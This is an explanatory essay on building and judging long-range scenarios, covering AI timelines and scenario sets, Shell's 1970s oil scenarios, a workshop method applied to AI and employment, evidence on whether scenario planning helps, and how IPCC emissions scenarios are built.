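# Building and judging long-range scenarios for transformative AI

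## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions. Armies, companies, governments and climate scientists write scenarios when they have to plan for decades they cannot predict. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were using scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought them into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, 2026). More recently, researchers have written them about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

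The word comes from the theatre, where it covered the plot and also the instructions for stage hands and scene changes. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took it over for his stories of how a war might start and escalate, after Hollywood had dropped it in favour of "screenplay". He reportedly liked the stress it put on making a story rather than on forecasting. Scholars have complained ever since that nobody agrees what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested the complaint by comparing more than 400 full and partial definitions, and found a good deal of agreement. A scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, it is possible and plausible, it takes the form of a story, and it belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. (They drew mostly on one school of scenario planning, so some of the agreement is agreement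 among colleagues.)

People who write about AI often call a single story a scenario, even if it isn't part of a set. Convergence Analysis, a research group that proposed a programme of AI scenario planning in 2024, counts any possible pathway of AI development and deployment as an AI scenario, whether it is described year by year or in one sentence. Because the word is used this broadly, it helps to have a separate term, "scenario set", for several contrasting scenarios designed to be used together.

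### One question, two kinds of answer

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Once the year is over, anyone can compare that forecast with the measured time horizon.

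Now take a longer question: how much of AI research will AI systems themselves be doing by 2035? A forecaster might give a 60% chance that, by the end of that year, they do at least nine tenths of the work that research staff at the leading AI companies did in 2025. (The figures are invented, as are the stories that follow.) Someone who answers with scenarios might write these:

- The loop closes. By 2029 AI systems choose the experiments as well as running them. Each generation of models designs the next one faster, years of progress fit into months, and most of it happens inside the companies, where outsiders cannot see it.
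- The queue for chips. AI systems do nearly all the coding, analysis and writing-up. But experiments have to wait for hardware and good ideas get harder to find, so the field moves in 2035 at about the speed of 2026.
- The signature. After a serious accident in 2028, governments require a person to approve every stage of training. AI systems could do the whole job by 2032, and the law keeps people doing half of it.

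The forecaster's event happens both when the loop closes and when the chips run short, so a scorer would mark those two worlds the same, even though they would be very different to live in or govern. This contrast also appears in the actual debate. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that more automation of research may be needed just to keep up the present pace. The signature story also shows that the outcome depends on someone's choice, which a probability alone hides.

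Nothing in the three stories indicates which one to expect. They also leave out some possibilities, such as investors losing patience and research budgets collapsing.

Some work falls between a scenario and a forecast. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Researchers can partly measure how well AI does AI research, but they disagree about what the measurements imply. METR therefore asked for predictions conditional on several hypothetical developments, in effect placing a forecast inside a very small scenario.

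### The main kinds

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They include the first group because many practitioners call such predictions scenarios, though they acknowledge that Kahn would not have. Calling the first group forecasts avoids confusion and leaves two kinds of scenario, one about what can happen and one about how to reach a target.

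An exploratory scenario describes what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of these. In one of them, the economy grows substantially while many people lose their work and developers in a race neglect safety. A normative scenario describes a desired future and a way to reach it. One example is *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

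Scenario projects also differ in how many scenarios they present. *AI 2027*, an earlier work from the same group, is a single narrative running from the systems of 2025 to automated AI research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five contrasting scenarios.

Third, some scenarios are qualitative stories, while others are pathways calculated from a model's equations. "The Plateau", one of the Centre's five scenarios, is a story about models that keep getting smarter but still make basic reasoning errors. GATE, built by the research group Epoch AI, combines a projection of AI capability with a model of the economy, and users who change the assumptions get a different path. One scenario can be classified by all three distinctions. *AI 2040*, for example, is normative, single and told as a story.

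The people who choose which futures to describe also have some influence over what readers worry about. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers that use scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 are mainly about AI, and all but one of those 21 date from 2022 or later. The review repeats an earlier scholar's warning that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political".

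### What varies within a set and what stays fixed

A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the outcome and whose course nobody knows. People usually build a set of scenarios by varying two or more of these factors. The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few developers control the most advanced systems, though it warns that neither axis is precisely defined. In the invented example above, the critical uncertainties are the supply of chips and the behaviour of governments.

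A predetermined element is a development already so far under way that it appears in every scenario of a set. The UK government treats rising AI capability almost as a predetermined element. Even if progress slows sharply before 2030, its analysts expect that companies could still gain by finding new ways to build AI into products. Treating a development as predetermined is a risky judgement, because a mistake undermines every scenario in the set.

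A baseline scenario is a reference for comparing other scenarios, and it often assumes no new policy. Sarma and colleagues rest most of their analysis on something like a baseline, in which investment, scaling and improvement all continue, at whatever rate. They acknowledge that another "AI winter", a long slump in research, is possible but don't develop that case. A baseline only fixes a point of comparison, and its author may think it unlikely, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast.

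### Why AI in particular

The most obvious reason to use scenarios for transformative AI is that informed people disagree about its timing by decades. The dates below come from the RAND review, except the last two, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute and assume that the event happens this century.

| Forecasters | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
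| AI researchers, 2023 survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by the site's criteria | about 2033 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

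Because medians obscure outlying views, Sarma and colleagues also group experts by their reasoning. Those who think today's methods will suffice with more computing power expect AGI (for the review, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think the methods need targeted improvements expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. A further group has more doubts about the speed of economic change than about the technology, and expects the economy to be transformed in the 2040s or later, regardless of progress in the laboratories. The review deserves a little caution because language models drafted most of its text and it is not presented as a systematic survey. Four researchers directed the drafting and checked the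 citations.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. The researchers surveyed in 2023 placed "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" 69 years apart, although the terms sound similar. The review defines high-level machine intelligence once as machines that outperform humans at every task and once as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Other forecasters pick even narrower targets. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 can also agree with an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045, because one is dating a capability and the other its consequences.

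Differences in definition do not fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a tournament on the risk of human extinction, superforecasters and subject experts argued for months and ended about as far apart as they began. Convergence Analysis gives this failure to reach agreement as a main reason to use scenarios alongside forecasts.

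Forecast dates also change. The Metaculus median stood at about 2070 in 2020. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. In its data, all but one of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A plan tied to such dates would have needed rewriting for later dates and then for earlier ones within sixteen months.

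We cannot yet tell which forecasters to trust about AGI. It has not arrived, so none of them has a track record on it, and skill at questions that resolve within a year may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence staffs prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. This seems right, although scenarios do not remove the disagreement, since people who differ over dates will also differ over scenarios. But writing a scenario does force them to show which assumption their disagreement depends on.

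### How people judge a scenario

Nobody can score a scenario on the day it appears, so foresight researchers apply other tests. Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026), in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, use a convenient list of five:

- Plausibility: the scenario could happen.
- Consistency: no part of it contradicts another part, logically or causally.
- Usefulness: it offers insight that supports a decision.
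- Novelty: it challenges what people already believe.
- Difference: it departs in kind from the way things work today and is more than a variation on the same theme. For a set, the definition that Spaniol and Rowland put together asks for something further, that the scenarios be meaningful alternatives to one another.

Plausibility causes the most trouble, because readers take "could happen" to mean "probably will". Wiek, Keeler and colleagues distinguish it from probability, consistency and desirability in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*. Frattini and colleagues call plausibility a deliberately low bar.

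They tried the tests on a scenario of their own, in which AI "engines" build and update software directly from users' requests. Four managers in the software industry rated it from 1 to 5. All four gave consistency a 4 or a 5. On plausibility, three gave it a 5 and one, who doubted that engineers can ever put all their know-how into words, gave it a 2. One of the managers who found it fully plausible gave novelty only a 3 because their company already builds new products in much this way. Four ratings, collected by the researcher who had just presented the scenario, prove very little, but the managers' reasons suggest that novelty and plausibility depend heavily on the reader.

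Consistency seems to be the easiest test to pass. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, participants produced an average of three scenarios each, which did better on coherence than on any other criterion. The scenarios also tended to be a baseline, a best case and a worst case, which differ only weakly because they are the same story with better or worse outcomes.

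In *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023) add transparency and traceability to the list, so that an outsider can see which choices produced the story. They also consider the number of scenarios in a set, since two encourage either-or thinking and twenty are too many to work with. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) add creativity and note that there is little research on how to ensure quality. The tests are best read as practitioners' working rules, because showing that passing them matters would require evidence that scenarios change what their users do, and Gall and colleagues found few studies of that question.

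A scenario for AI should also be checkable, meaning that an observer can tell over the years whether the world is moving towards it. Frattini and colleagues write that nobody can falsify a future scenario in the short term. This is true of the end state, but much less so of the steps towards it. They plan to watch for signposts, which are observable events or measurements that show which scenario is unfolding. One signpost is whether companies start to test the written instructions for their AI agents the way they test code.

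A writer cannot do well on all of these tests at once. Fewer readers will find a scenario plausible if it departs far from what they expect, and according to Gall and colleagues, people make more use of scenarios they find plausible. An author who wants an audience therefore has a reason to stay close to conventional opinion. Making the scenarios in a set more different from one another also makes the most extreme ones harder to believe.

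The sharpest conflict is over detail, which makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. "AI will greatly speed up research" commits its author to almost nothing, whereas readers can check "By 2029 AI systems choose the experiments" when that year comes. A story with thirty such specific statements gives them thirty chances to see where the author went wrong. But all thirty have to come true for the whole story to be right, so a very detailed scenario will almost certainly fail as a whole. Its value as evidence then depends on which parts failed and whether the rest of the story relied on them.

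## How do companies plan with scenarios, and has it helped them?

The most famous business scenarios are those Shell's planners showed their managers before October 1973, when Arab oil producers imposed an embargo and the price of oil shot up. That story drew other companies' attention to the method. According to Shell (2013), its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Pierre Wack and Michael Jefferson, who both worked on Shell's scenarios, have left more complicated accounts that don't fully agree with each other.

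### Shell before the oil shock

From 1965 Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered every stage from the well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Because oil projects take longer than six years, the company also ran studies of the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look 15 years ahead. The studies all found that spare capacity would soon run out, bargaining power would shift from buyers to sellers, and the Gulf states would be able to hold back production.

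*A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) dates Shell's scenario work to 1968, when Ted Newland, who worked under head of planning Jimmy Davidson, got involved with Herman Kahn's institute. Wack joined them from Shell's French company in 1971. Davidson wanted someone who could hold the attention of senior executives, and Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Wack as a former magazine editor interested in Eastern philosophy and mysticism.

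Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his first attempts disappointed him. In 1970, an experiment in France combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open its protected oil market. The obvious strategies for the four resulting scenarios contradicted one another. The head office's first set, in 1971, had a surprise-free scenario, one in which producing governments tripled their tax on oil, one with low growth, and one with a shift to coal and nuclear power. Executives who regularly decided whether to risk $50 million on exploratory drilling could not use these scenarios.

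Wack concluded that the scenarios listed uncertainties without explaining them. Drilling decisions draw on geology, but the scenarios had no comparable analysis behind them. He therefore looked first for predetermined elements, the coming effects of events that have already happened. For example, he wrote that if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, you know that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days after that.

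For oil, the equivalent of the rain was the self-interest of the producing countries. The team asked how much oil each country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but no good use for the money that 20 million barrels a day would bring in, while Indonesia needed money but lacked the oil. No country had both ample reserves and an ample need to spend, so none had a reason to pump as much as the world wanted. Meanwhile, imports into the United States, Europe and Japan were growing faster every year. The planners could treat a tight market and a steep price rise as practically settled, though the date, the size of the rise and the reactions of governments remained uncertain.

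In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. The Family A scenarios assumed that supply would be disrupted in 1975, when the oil companies' price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. They differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody solved the problem. Family B was meant to be unbelievable to managers. It included the "three-miracles" scenario, which described what would have to happen for business as usual to continue. Explorers would have to strike oil in every province at once, producers would have to deplete their fields as fast as customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's own explorers gave each province about a 30% chance of yielding what was needed. If there were five provinces, for example, and their results were independent, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.3⁵, or about one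 in 400.

Top management was impressed. It extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and began informally warning the governments of oil-importing countries. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that his real job was to change how managers saw the world. In the 1973 version he dropped family B and treated the disruption as certain, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. He also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis arrived 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

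The crisis came two years earlier than in family A, and it was set off by a war rather than a negotiation. Wack says that Shell then decentralised further, because the shock would hit each country differently, and that this helped it adjust faster. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell also sold its surplus oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while rivals were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. Neither claim comes with an estimate of what Shell would have done without scenarios.

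### A colleague's version

Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, a few months after the shock, and worked on the scenarios for five years. His account includes figures from the internal scenario books. In a study from January 1971, the planners could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the January 1973 book, the highest price was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". Jefferson writes that he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, and that the actual rise was in line with this. So the planners foresaw the kind of event but badly underestimated its size.

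The accounts also disagree about dates and credit. Wack places "the Rapids" in the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson first finds the term in a book of October 1974 and credits another colleague, Gareth Price, while an admiring profile of Wack in the magazine strategy+business says Wack coined it in 1975. If Jefferson is right, Shell's managers first read about the rapids a year after the turbulence the term described had begun. He does confirm that a warning went out before the embargo, in a 38-page paper of May 1973, though the paper called its scenario "an extreme assumption".

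Some of Shell's decisions based on its scenarios turned out badly. The 1971 set was a good warning about oil, but it also suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out its share in 1981. Davidson later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to the investments in coal and nuclear power.

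The two senior planners, Wack and Newland, did not repeat their success. After the shock, they took seriously a scenario of renewed prosperity called "A New Belle Epoque", which most of the team doubted. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opposition to the Shah of Iran would lead to the Shah's overthrow, but only one member of the team supported Jefferson. The Shah fell in 1979 and oil prices jumped again. Jefferson thinks the scenarios helped most when they reduced enthusiasm for heavy investment. He used them to persuade the chemicals planners that a restocking of inventories was not a recovery, and in 1981 to discourage an expansion of refining.

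Jefferson is hardly neutral, since by his own account he correctly predicted the price, then the fall of the Shah, then the later drop in prices. But the books he cites have dates and page numbers, so they are better evidence than anyone's memory of who predicted what.

Over the following decades, Shell's scenarios were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In January 1976 they showed nuclear power approaching half of electricity generation by 1990, but by June 1978 Shell had ruled out any significant advance because the plants took too long to build. One of the two 1992 scenarios showed solar and other renewable power undercutting fossil fuels in many places by 2020, which was a good call. Some successes were to be expected, though, because Shell published contrasting scenarios for fifty years. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent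 Environment*, followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that its scenarios had missed some major developments.

Shell still plans with scenarios. Its 2025 Energy Security Scenarios combine stories with a quantitative model of the energy system, and show how geopolitics, supply bottlenecks and scarce resources can speed up or slow the spread of a technology. The Centre for Future Generations used them as one of the templates for its own AI scenarios, since AI also depends on hardware and electric power.

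### The workshop method, worked on an AI question

Most companies don't have a standing team like Shell's. They hold a workshop, usually crossing two uncertainties to get four stories. Wack had tried this in France and found it unhelpful. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) calls the four-story design a standard method, citing a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz.

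Unum Limited, the British arm of an American insurer, sells income protection, life and dental cover that employers provide to their staff. In 2025 it wanted to know whether its strategy for 2030 would still work given what AI might do to employment. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes the process Unum used, which was close to the textbook method. The steps below follow Unum's process as far as possible.

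1. Focal decision. The team names the choice that the scenarios must inform. For Unum this was the strategy that its board would see in draft in May 2025.
2. Driving forces. The team lists what could change the outcome. Unum started from what its executives already believed, which Ramirez and colleagues call the "ghost scenario": present trends continue and AI disrupts employment moderately. Checking these beliefs produced 15 topics, from public health care to jobs.
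3. Ranking. The team sorts the forces by importance and uncertainty. Predetermined elements, such as the ageing of the workforce, go into every story, and the critical uncertainties become candidates for the axes.
4. Two axes. Environmental Protection's *What Were They Thinking!?* (2001), a trade magazine's guide, advises picking two uncertain, high-impact drivers that do not depend much on each other. Unum settled on whether AI mainly displaces jobs or creates skilled ones, and on how far the government intervenes, above all in the labour market.
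5. Stories. Each combination becomes an account of how the world got there. Unum's groups received cards with opposing claims and had to find a plausible chain of events leading to 2040. The company kept three new scenarios beside the ghost scenario.
6. Implications. The team tries the strategy in each story. Paul Schoemaker, a scholar and consultant who appears in a film by Shell, says that such stress testing is the most common use he sees, ahead of finding new options and educating staff.
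7. Signposts. The team decides what to watch for in the following years.

With Unum's axes, the four stories might look like this. (They are invented, and so is the plan they test, which is to grow by selling more income protection to large employers of office workers.)

| | Government stands back | Government intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI creates skilled jobs** | Payrolls and salaries rise, and employers compete for staff with better benefits. The plan works. | Jobs grow, but the state makes sick pay more generous. Employers see less need for private cover. |
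| **AI displaces jobs** | Clients halve their office staff. Premiums fall with headcount, even though the clients are thriving. | The state supports displaced workers and looks for firms to run the scheme. The old product shrinks and a public contract appears. |

The plan succeeds in one of the four scenarios. It fails worst where the insurer's clients do well, so a forecast of their profits would not reveal the problem. A policy that workers can keep when they leave their employer looks better, because it would sell in scenarios where people lose their jobs and do little harm in the others. To see which scenario is unfolding, the insurer could watch three signposts: the number of insured staff per client, vacancies for graduates, and any bill on statutory sick pay.

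Unum's executives discussed the finished scenarios in March 2025, two months after the project began. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that using language models to write the narratives from the team's notes cut the time for that step by 40%. They also report that the exercise clarified how the main uncertainties affected the company's choices. One co-author is a strategy manager at Unum, so their account is closer to a testimonial than an evaluation.

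Planners still often use four scenarios. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) offers business leaders four trajectories to plan with. It begins with news from the previous six months, in which Snyder sees signals pointing in very different directions. Such signals are useful as signposts only if the planning team has decided beforehand what each would indicate.

### What two axes leave out

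The two axes in the example are less independent than they look. If AI put a large share of office workers out of a job, voters would press the government to act, so the story in which the government stands back might not last beyond the next election. Even so, the grid gives that story as much space as the others.

An axis can also treat two outcomes as opposites when they may occur together. Unum's first axis sets displaced jobs against skilled new jobs that raise productivity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030, and its extreme scenario combines a productivity boom with mass displacement: output grows by 15% a year while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An insurer whose grid put these at opposite ends could easily overlook a future in which its clients are rich and have few employees.

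Choosing two axes also leaves out every other factor. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI agents can do ordinary office tasks reliably, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, whether anyone can freely download powerful models, and whether the major powers agree to limit development. It treated each as a yes-or-no question. A planner who chose two of the nine as axes would have four scenarios, each standing for 128 combinations of the other seven. Some of those differences would matter a great deal to an insurer, such as whether there is a cyberattack on the scale the Centre considers, with more than $100 billion in damage. The Centre used one of the methods that can handle more than two factors.

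A scenario grid also leaves out timing. AI could create jobs until 2030 and destroy them afterwards, and a company that had read its early signposts correctly would then be planning for the wrong scenario.

Planners accept these losses because people can remember four stories. In his second article of 1985, also titled *Scenarios*, Wack calls a set of six that a futurist showed him "impenetrable". Wack had presented six himself in 1972 and later admitted that this was far too many. His more serious objection to the grid was that crossing two obvious uncertainties teaches managers nothing about the forces behind them. For Unum, his approach would mean looking for changes in AI that have already happened but have not yet affected its payroll. One candidate is the gap between what current models can do and what employers use them for.

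### Evidence that it helps

Shell's success is weak evidence for scenario planning in general, because we mostly hear about the successes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits "Brave New World", one of four scenarios at the delivery company UPS, with persuading management to invest in retail locations, but says that evidence beyond such anecdotes is almost nonexistent. According to Phadnis and colleagues, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using scenarios by 1981. If each of those 380 companies had included one upheaval that had a 5% chance of happening anyway, about 19 would have had a story like Shell's to tell, and the other 361 would have had little reason to publish theirs. Shell's planners do deserve more credit than a lucky guesser, since they had sound reasons for expecting a tight market. But to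 know how often such reasoning succeeds, we would also need to know about the failures.

Comparing companies that use scenarios with companies that don't would give better evidence of whether scenarios help. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis did this in 2001 and found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the causation could run the other way, since strong companies can better afford planners. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning is effective but rarely supports this with robust or standardised evidence.

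Experiments can settle the direction of cause, at least for judgement. Phadnis and colleagues searched for such experiments and found three, all with students. In one from 1993, business students widened the ranges around their estimates after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another from 1996, psychology students became more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago. In the third, from 2013, scenarios reportedly made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded and more satisfied with their decisions.

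Phadnis and colleagues then ran three studies with experts in workshops where American transport agencies were weighing real investments over a 30-year horizon. Each expert judged the investments before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

- Confidence barely moved. At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after seeing all the scenarios, yet average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. A state transport department gave a similar result.
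- Opinions followed the assigned scenario. When an expert at the port changed their mind about an investment that looked useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, against 47% for changed judgements overall. Where the investment looked wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, against 53% overall.
- Certainty protected opinions. Experts who began fully certain changed about 36% of their judgements, in a study where the average was 71%.
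- Flexibility gained ground. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way to invest fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

The last of these results is the most encouraging, because scenario planning is supposed to teach people to keep their options open. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people and the statistical test treated them as independent. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have done as much. The second result is partly circular, since an investment counted as "useful" in a scenario if the experts assigned to that scenario had voted for it. Still, the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each profession, and people who spent a morning on one scenario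 leaned towards the investments that suited it. A single vivid story about AI would probably affect its readers in the same way.

All of this concerns what people think, and organisations often don't go on to change what they do. Chermack and colleagues, who advocate the method, describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that publish climate scenarios. Many treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a changed investment or business model. Chermack and colleagues also describe how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and foreign rivals. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote replacements that preserved the centre's traditional role. A private company has been flying NASA's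 astronauts since 2020. One of the rejected ideas, that the centre should link NASA with commercial and international partners, later shaped its alliances. However, the account comes from a NASA veteran of more than thirty years, and nobody can say how much of that change would have happened without the scenarios.

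## How are the IPCC's emissions scenarios built, and how did they compare with actual emissions?

Climate researchers have published their scenarios since 1990, with figures for emissions at regular intervals out to 2100, so anyone can compare them with actual emissions. Outsiders can rarely check companies' scenarios this way, because companies mostly keep them private.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies on scenarios because climate models cannot predict how much coal people will burn. The models calculate how the air, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases, but modellers have to supply the amount of gas as an input. In the earliest experiments, they doubled the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air or raised it by a fixed percentage each year. *The use of climate information to estimate future mortality* explains that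 this gave useful information about a warmer climate but did not show when it might arrive.

The IPCC commissioned only the first three sets of what people still call "the IPCC's scenarios". *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) reports that the panel neither develops nor owns the current ones. They come from a group of researchers within the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). CMIP asks dozens of climate modelling centres to run the same experiments so that others can compare the results.

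### The first three sets

The 1990 set had four scenarios: a baseline labelled "business as usual", one with low emissions, and two in which governments adopt climate policies. The "business as usual" label drew criticism at IPCC meetings and the panel dropped it, according to Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*. The panel's mandate for the next two sets excluded new climate policies, so emissions in those scenarios could fall only for other reasons, such as better technology or rules against air pollution.

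The 1992 set had six scenarios, IS92a to IS92f, which differed in population, income and fossil fuel resources. The third set, published in 2000 in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), began with written stories. SRES crossed two uncertainties, much as a company does in a scenario workshop: whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. This gave four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. Modelling teams turned them into 40 numerical scenarios, and SRES used six of these as illustrative examples.

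Three of the six illustrative scenarios belong to A1, the storyline of rapid growth in a converging world, and differ in their energy sources. With heavy use of fossil fuels, A1 has some of the highest total emissions of the century. With a switch to other energy sources, it falls into the lowest of the four categories that Pedersen and colleagues use. The choice of energy source was on neither axis, yet it could move a storyline from the top of the range to the bottom. SRES did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and other researchers have since debated that decision and the storylines' internal consistency.

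### Starting from the end result

Writing stories first is slow because climate modellers can't start their calculations until economists have turned the stories into emissions. In 2007, with another IPCC report to prepare for, the researchers reversed the order. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, recalls that the teams responsible for writing new stories did not have time to start from scratch. They agreed to supply greenhouse gas concentrations first and describe plausible societies later.

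The result was four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, published in 2011. Each is named after its radiative forcing in 2100, the change that human emissions make to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. RCP2.6 ends at 2.6 watts per square metre and RCP8.5 at 8.5, with RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 in between. Some readers have mistaken these numbers for temperatures. According to Schmidt, the teams chose the four to span 99% of the scenarios already in the literature.

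The stories followed in 2017 as five "shared socioeconomic pathways", or SSPs:

- SSP1: sustainability
- SSP2: middle of the road
- SSP3: regional rivalry
- SSP4: inequality
- SSP5: fossil-fuelled development

A full scenario joins a story to a level of forcing, so SSP5-8.5 is a fossil-fuelled world that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre.

Working backwards saved years. It also suited the physics, because a climate model responds to gases the same way whether they come from a rich, cooperative world or a poor, divided one, so researchers can combine one climate result with many social stories. But the method also puts pressure on researchers to invent a society that fits a number. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that this is how RCP8.5 acquired its unbelievable assumptions about coal, and that researchers should start with the society.

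### From a story to a temperature

The tool that turns stories into numbers is an integrated assessment model. It starts from assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of technologies and government policy. From these it works out how much energy people will use, which fuels and machines will supply it, what will happen to farmland and forests, and how much greenhouse gas will result. A simple identity, named after the economist Yoichi Kaya, shows how the main assumptions combine:

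CO2 emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

For small changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that population grows by 0.5% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per unit of GDP falls by 1.5% and CO2 per unit of energy by 0.3%. Emissions then grow by about 0.7% a year and are about 70% higher after 75 years. If energy per unit of GDP falls by 2.5% a year instead, emissions end up about 20% lower than at the start. Because changing one assumption by one percentage point can turn rising emissions into falling ones, modellers can disagree widely even when their arithmetic is correct.

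The newest set, made for the seventh round of CMIP, shows the whole process. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios, mostly in words. In the "High" scenario, the world abandons climate policy, stops cooperating on environmental problems and returns to fossil fuels, while clean technology develops slowly. Modelling teams tried this description with the social assumptions of both SSP3 and SSP5 and got fairly similar emissions. The organisers chose SSP3 because its divided world would find it harder to adapt to the warming, which made it more interesting to study. They selected one model's run as the official version, or "marker", and adjusted its figures to start from actual emissions in 2023.

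The scenarios are then run through climate models. In earlier rounds, every modelling centre used the same prescribed concentrations of CO2. In the new round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle start from emissions instead and calculate how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb. This should give a wider range of temperatures that better reflects the uncertainty. Because the full models take a long time to run, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, made early estimates by running a simple climate model 841 times with different settings. The median for the High scenario was 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with the late nineteenth century.

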